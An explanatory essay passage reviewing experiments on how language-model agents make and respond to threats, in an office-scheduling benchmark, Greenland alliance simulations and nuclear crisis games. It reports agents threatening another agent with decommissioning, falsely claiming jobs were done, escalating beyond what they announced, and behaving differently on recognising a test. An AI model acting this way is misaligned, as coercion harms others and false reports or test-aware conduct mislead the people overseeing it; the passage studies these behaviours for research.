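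Agents also had to decide what to report after Atlas refused. In a version that offered no way to report failure, Grok and Gemini each falsely claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the job was done. When they could report failure, Grok never made this claim and Gemini made it once, but both continued to threaten Atlas.

Some of these messages were not threats in the sense used for Alice. In the scenario, Atlas was going to be decommissioned if it failed to deliver, so an agent that repeated this was warning of something that would happen anyway. An agent that offered to have Atlas removed was closer to making a threat, but it would have lost nothing by having Atlas removed. The benchmark measures how readily agents use frightening language to get a job done, not whether they would carry out their threats.

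### Simulated crises

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams supplemented their model of the Greenland dispute with 3,604 simulated games. Eight language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution, applying economic pressure or conceding.

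When the prompt presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, escalation rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent of actions, although the researchers had not told the models to coerce anyone. Escalation means military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements or a threat to leave the alliance. All eight models moved in the same direction. A combined score that also counts lies and broken norms rose by 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 0.183 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6.

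A version of the prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination produced an escalation rate of 10.9 per cent, about the same as the neutral version. Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing can offset coercive framing, but they tested the two framings in separate conditions. Their results show that the coercive prompt had an effect, but they don't show that adding legal language would cancel it.

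The archive contains 3,615 games, including 11 reruns. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of them as the output of a stand-in program that made no real calls to a language model. None of the Danish or Chinese games is clearly genuine, so they base their main results on the 2,572 English games. But 317 of those also came from the stand-in, and another 70 are uncertain.

The stand-in probably doesn't account for all of the rise in escalation. Assuming the 317 games were spread evenly over the conditions, the rate in the remaining games would still have risen from about 12 to 19 per cent even if the stand-in had always escalated under the coercive framing and never under the neutral one. The size of the effect is much less certain.

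In the equilibrium model, the United States applies pressure and Denmark accepts. The neutral games are a modest test of this prediction, and it failed in them, as the rate of cooperation was 87 per cent. Adl and Williams also expected more escalation when Russia was instructed to act as a spoiler, but the escalation rate was 16.1 per cent with the spoiler and 22.2 per cent without.

Payne (2026) studied threats between nuclear powers more closely in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose what to actually do without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

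Actions matched announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of low-stakes turns, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. Opponents that came to trust its announcements early on could therefore underestimate how far it would go in a nuclear crisis.

Payne reports that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible. The idea that a credible threat makes the target give in assumes a target that is sometimes willing to yield, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions in 329 turns of play. Against an opponent that never yields, a more credible threat may only add to the fear of being hit first.

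The scenarios partly explain this stubbornness. In some of them, the researcher told the models that backing down could cause their allies to desert them, so conceding looked risky from the start. The researcher cast the models as leaders for whom threats were a natural tool, but did not order them to make threats.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won six of those eight games, but lost all four of its games without one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's random-accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones can also change the percentages a great deal.

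### Are the costs real to the agents?

The central puzzle about threats is why anyone would carry one out at a loss, and none of these experiments presents a clear case of it. The scheduling assistant loses nothing by filing a bad review, and the office agent loses nothing by threatening Atlas. In Payne's crises, escalation can win territory, so an attack may be the best move even if the other side never received a demand. No agent in these experiments closely resembles Alice, who would lose 20 by attacking.

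It is also unclear what a loss means to a language model. Its payoffs are usually sentences in a prompt, and it keeps nothing when the conversation ends. Smith and colleagues answer that agents depend on tools, performance records and completing their tasks, and that others can threaten these whether or not an agent experiences harm. This is a reasonable basis for studying delegates, because Bob's shop can go offline whatever his agent feels. The important question is whether the agent weighs Bob's losses as he would.

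Experimenters could test whether agents respond to the thresholds in the theory by changing the payoffs and probabilities. If Bob's agent faces a demand for 40 and a possible loss of 100, it should refuse when the chance of an attack is 30 per cent and pay when it is 50 per cent, unless it follows a refusal policy. If Alice's agent would lose 60 instead of 20 by attacking, it should be less willing to attack after a refusal. The four experiments mostly vary instructions, roles and stories, so they can't show whether agents respond in these ways.

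### Incentives or norms?

There is some evidence that agents respond to incentives. In one version of the office test, the agent would lose a client account if the job wasn't done. When this penalty was removed, Gemini's false reports of success fell from around 20 to 5 in 30 conversations, while Grok's hardly changed. When Atlas refused because of a real scheduling conflict, GPT-5.2 and Grok applied somewhat less pressure, which makes sense if a threat can't free up Atlas's time. Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened Atlas's existence in every such conversation.

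Bargaining without threats allows a clearer comparison between language models and rational agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests language models in supply-chain negotiations against a benchmark agent that updates its beliefs and bargains optimally. More capable models secured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. They might also behave more as rational-choice theory predicts when making or facing threats, but we can't assume this, because developers also train models on how to respond to threats.

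Norms explain other results better. When the office instructions included a rule against coercion, all six models stopped threatening Atlas's existence. The Claude models mostly refused to threaten even when their instructions called for it and a threat might have won them the slot. These agents seem to consider whether they should make a threat, and not only what they would gain or lose by making it.

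A threatener loses just as much whether a model refuses to give in because it was trained to or because it calculated that it should. A trained norm of refusing may even be the better commitment, since the model doesn't reconsider it when a threat arrives. But a model whose norm ignores the size of the demand and of the threatened harm will sometimes refuse when refusing is disastrous and deters nobody.

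Such a norm also requires the model to recognise a threat. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which examines how models reason about both, not how well they coerce. Bob's agent would need to tell threats from offers to refuse Alice's demand without also turning down the host's honest offer.

### Do the results survive rewording?

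Wording affected these results, as it did in the surrogate-goal experiment. In the office test, the four models that made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations when the prompt called them Atlas's peer and hid the ladder. When it called them Atlas's manager, the figure rose to 166. The change of title also gave the models authority that a peer lacks, but the job, the refusal and the available moves stayed the same.

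Some findings were more robust. Hiding the ladder reduced the number of threats from Gemini and DeepSeek, but both still made them in most conversations, and the Claude models were among those that threatened least in either case. The increase under the manager label appeared in all ten office jobs. Grok and Gemini, the only two models tested against a copy of themselves as Atlas, were no gentler towards it.

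Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. DeepSeek's visible reasoning showed that it recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations under the manager label and in 4 of 30 under the peer label, while its threats stayed near the maximum in both. It tended to reach the highest step in the conversations where it recognised the test, so this awareness doesn't necessarily make an agent behave better. Smith and colleagues didn't control for it, and they note that a model might act more safely if it believed it was being observed, or more recklessly if it believed that nothing was at stake.

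Sensitivity to wording is more dangerous for a target than for a researcher, because the researcher measures how often an agent gives in on average over a set of prompts, while a threatener can look for the wording that works best. If Bob's agent refuses 90 per cent of demands in a standard test but always pays when a message is worded in one particular way, a threatener who finds that wording will almost never be refused.
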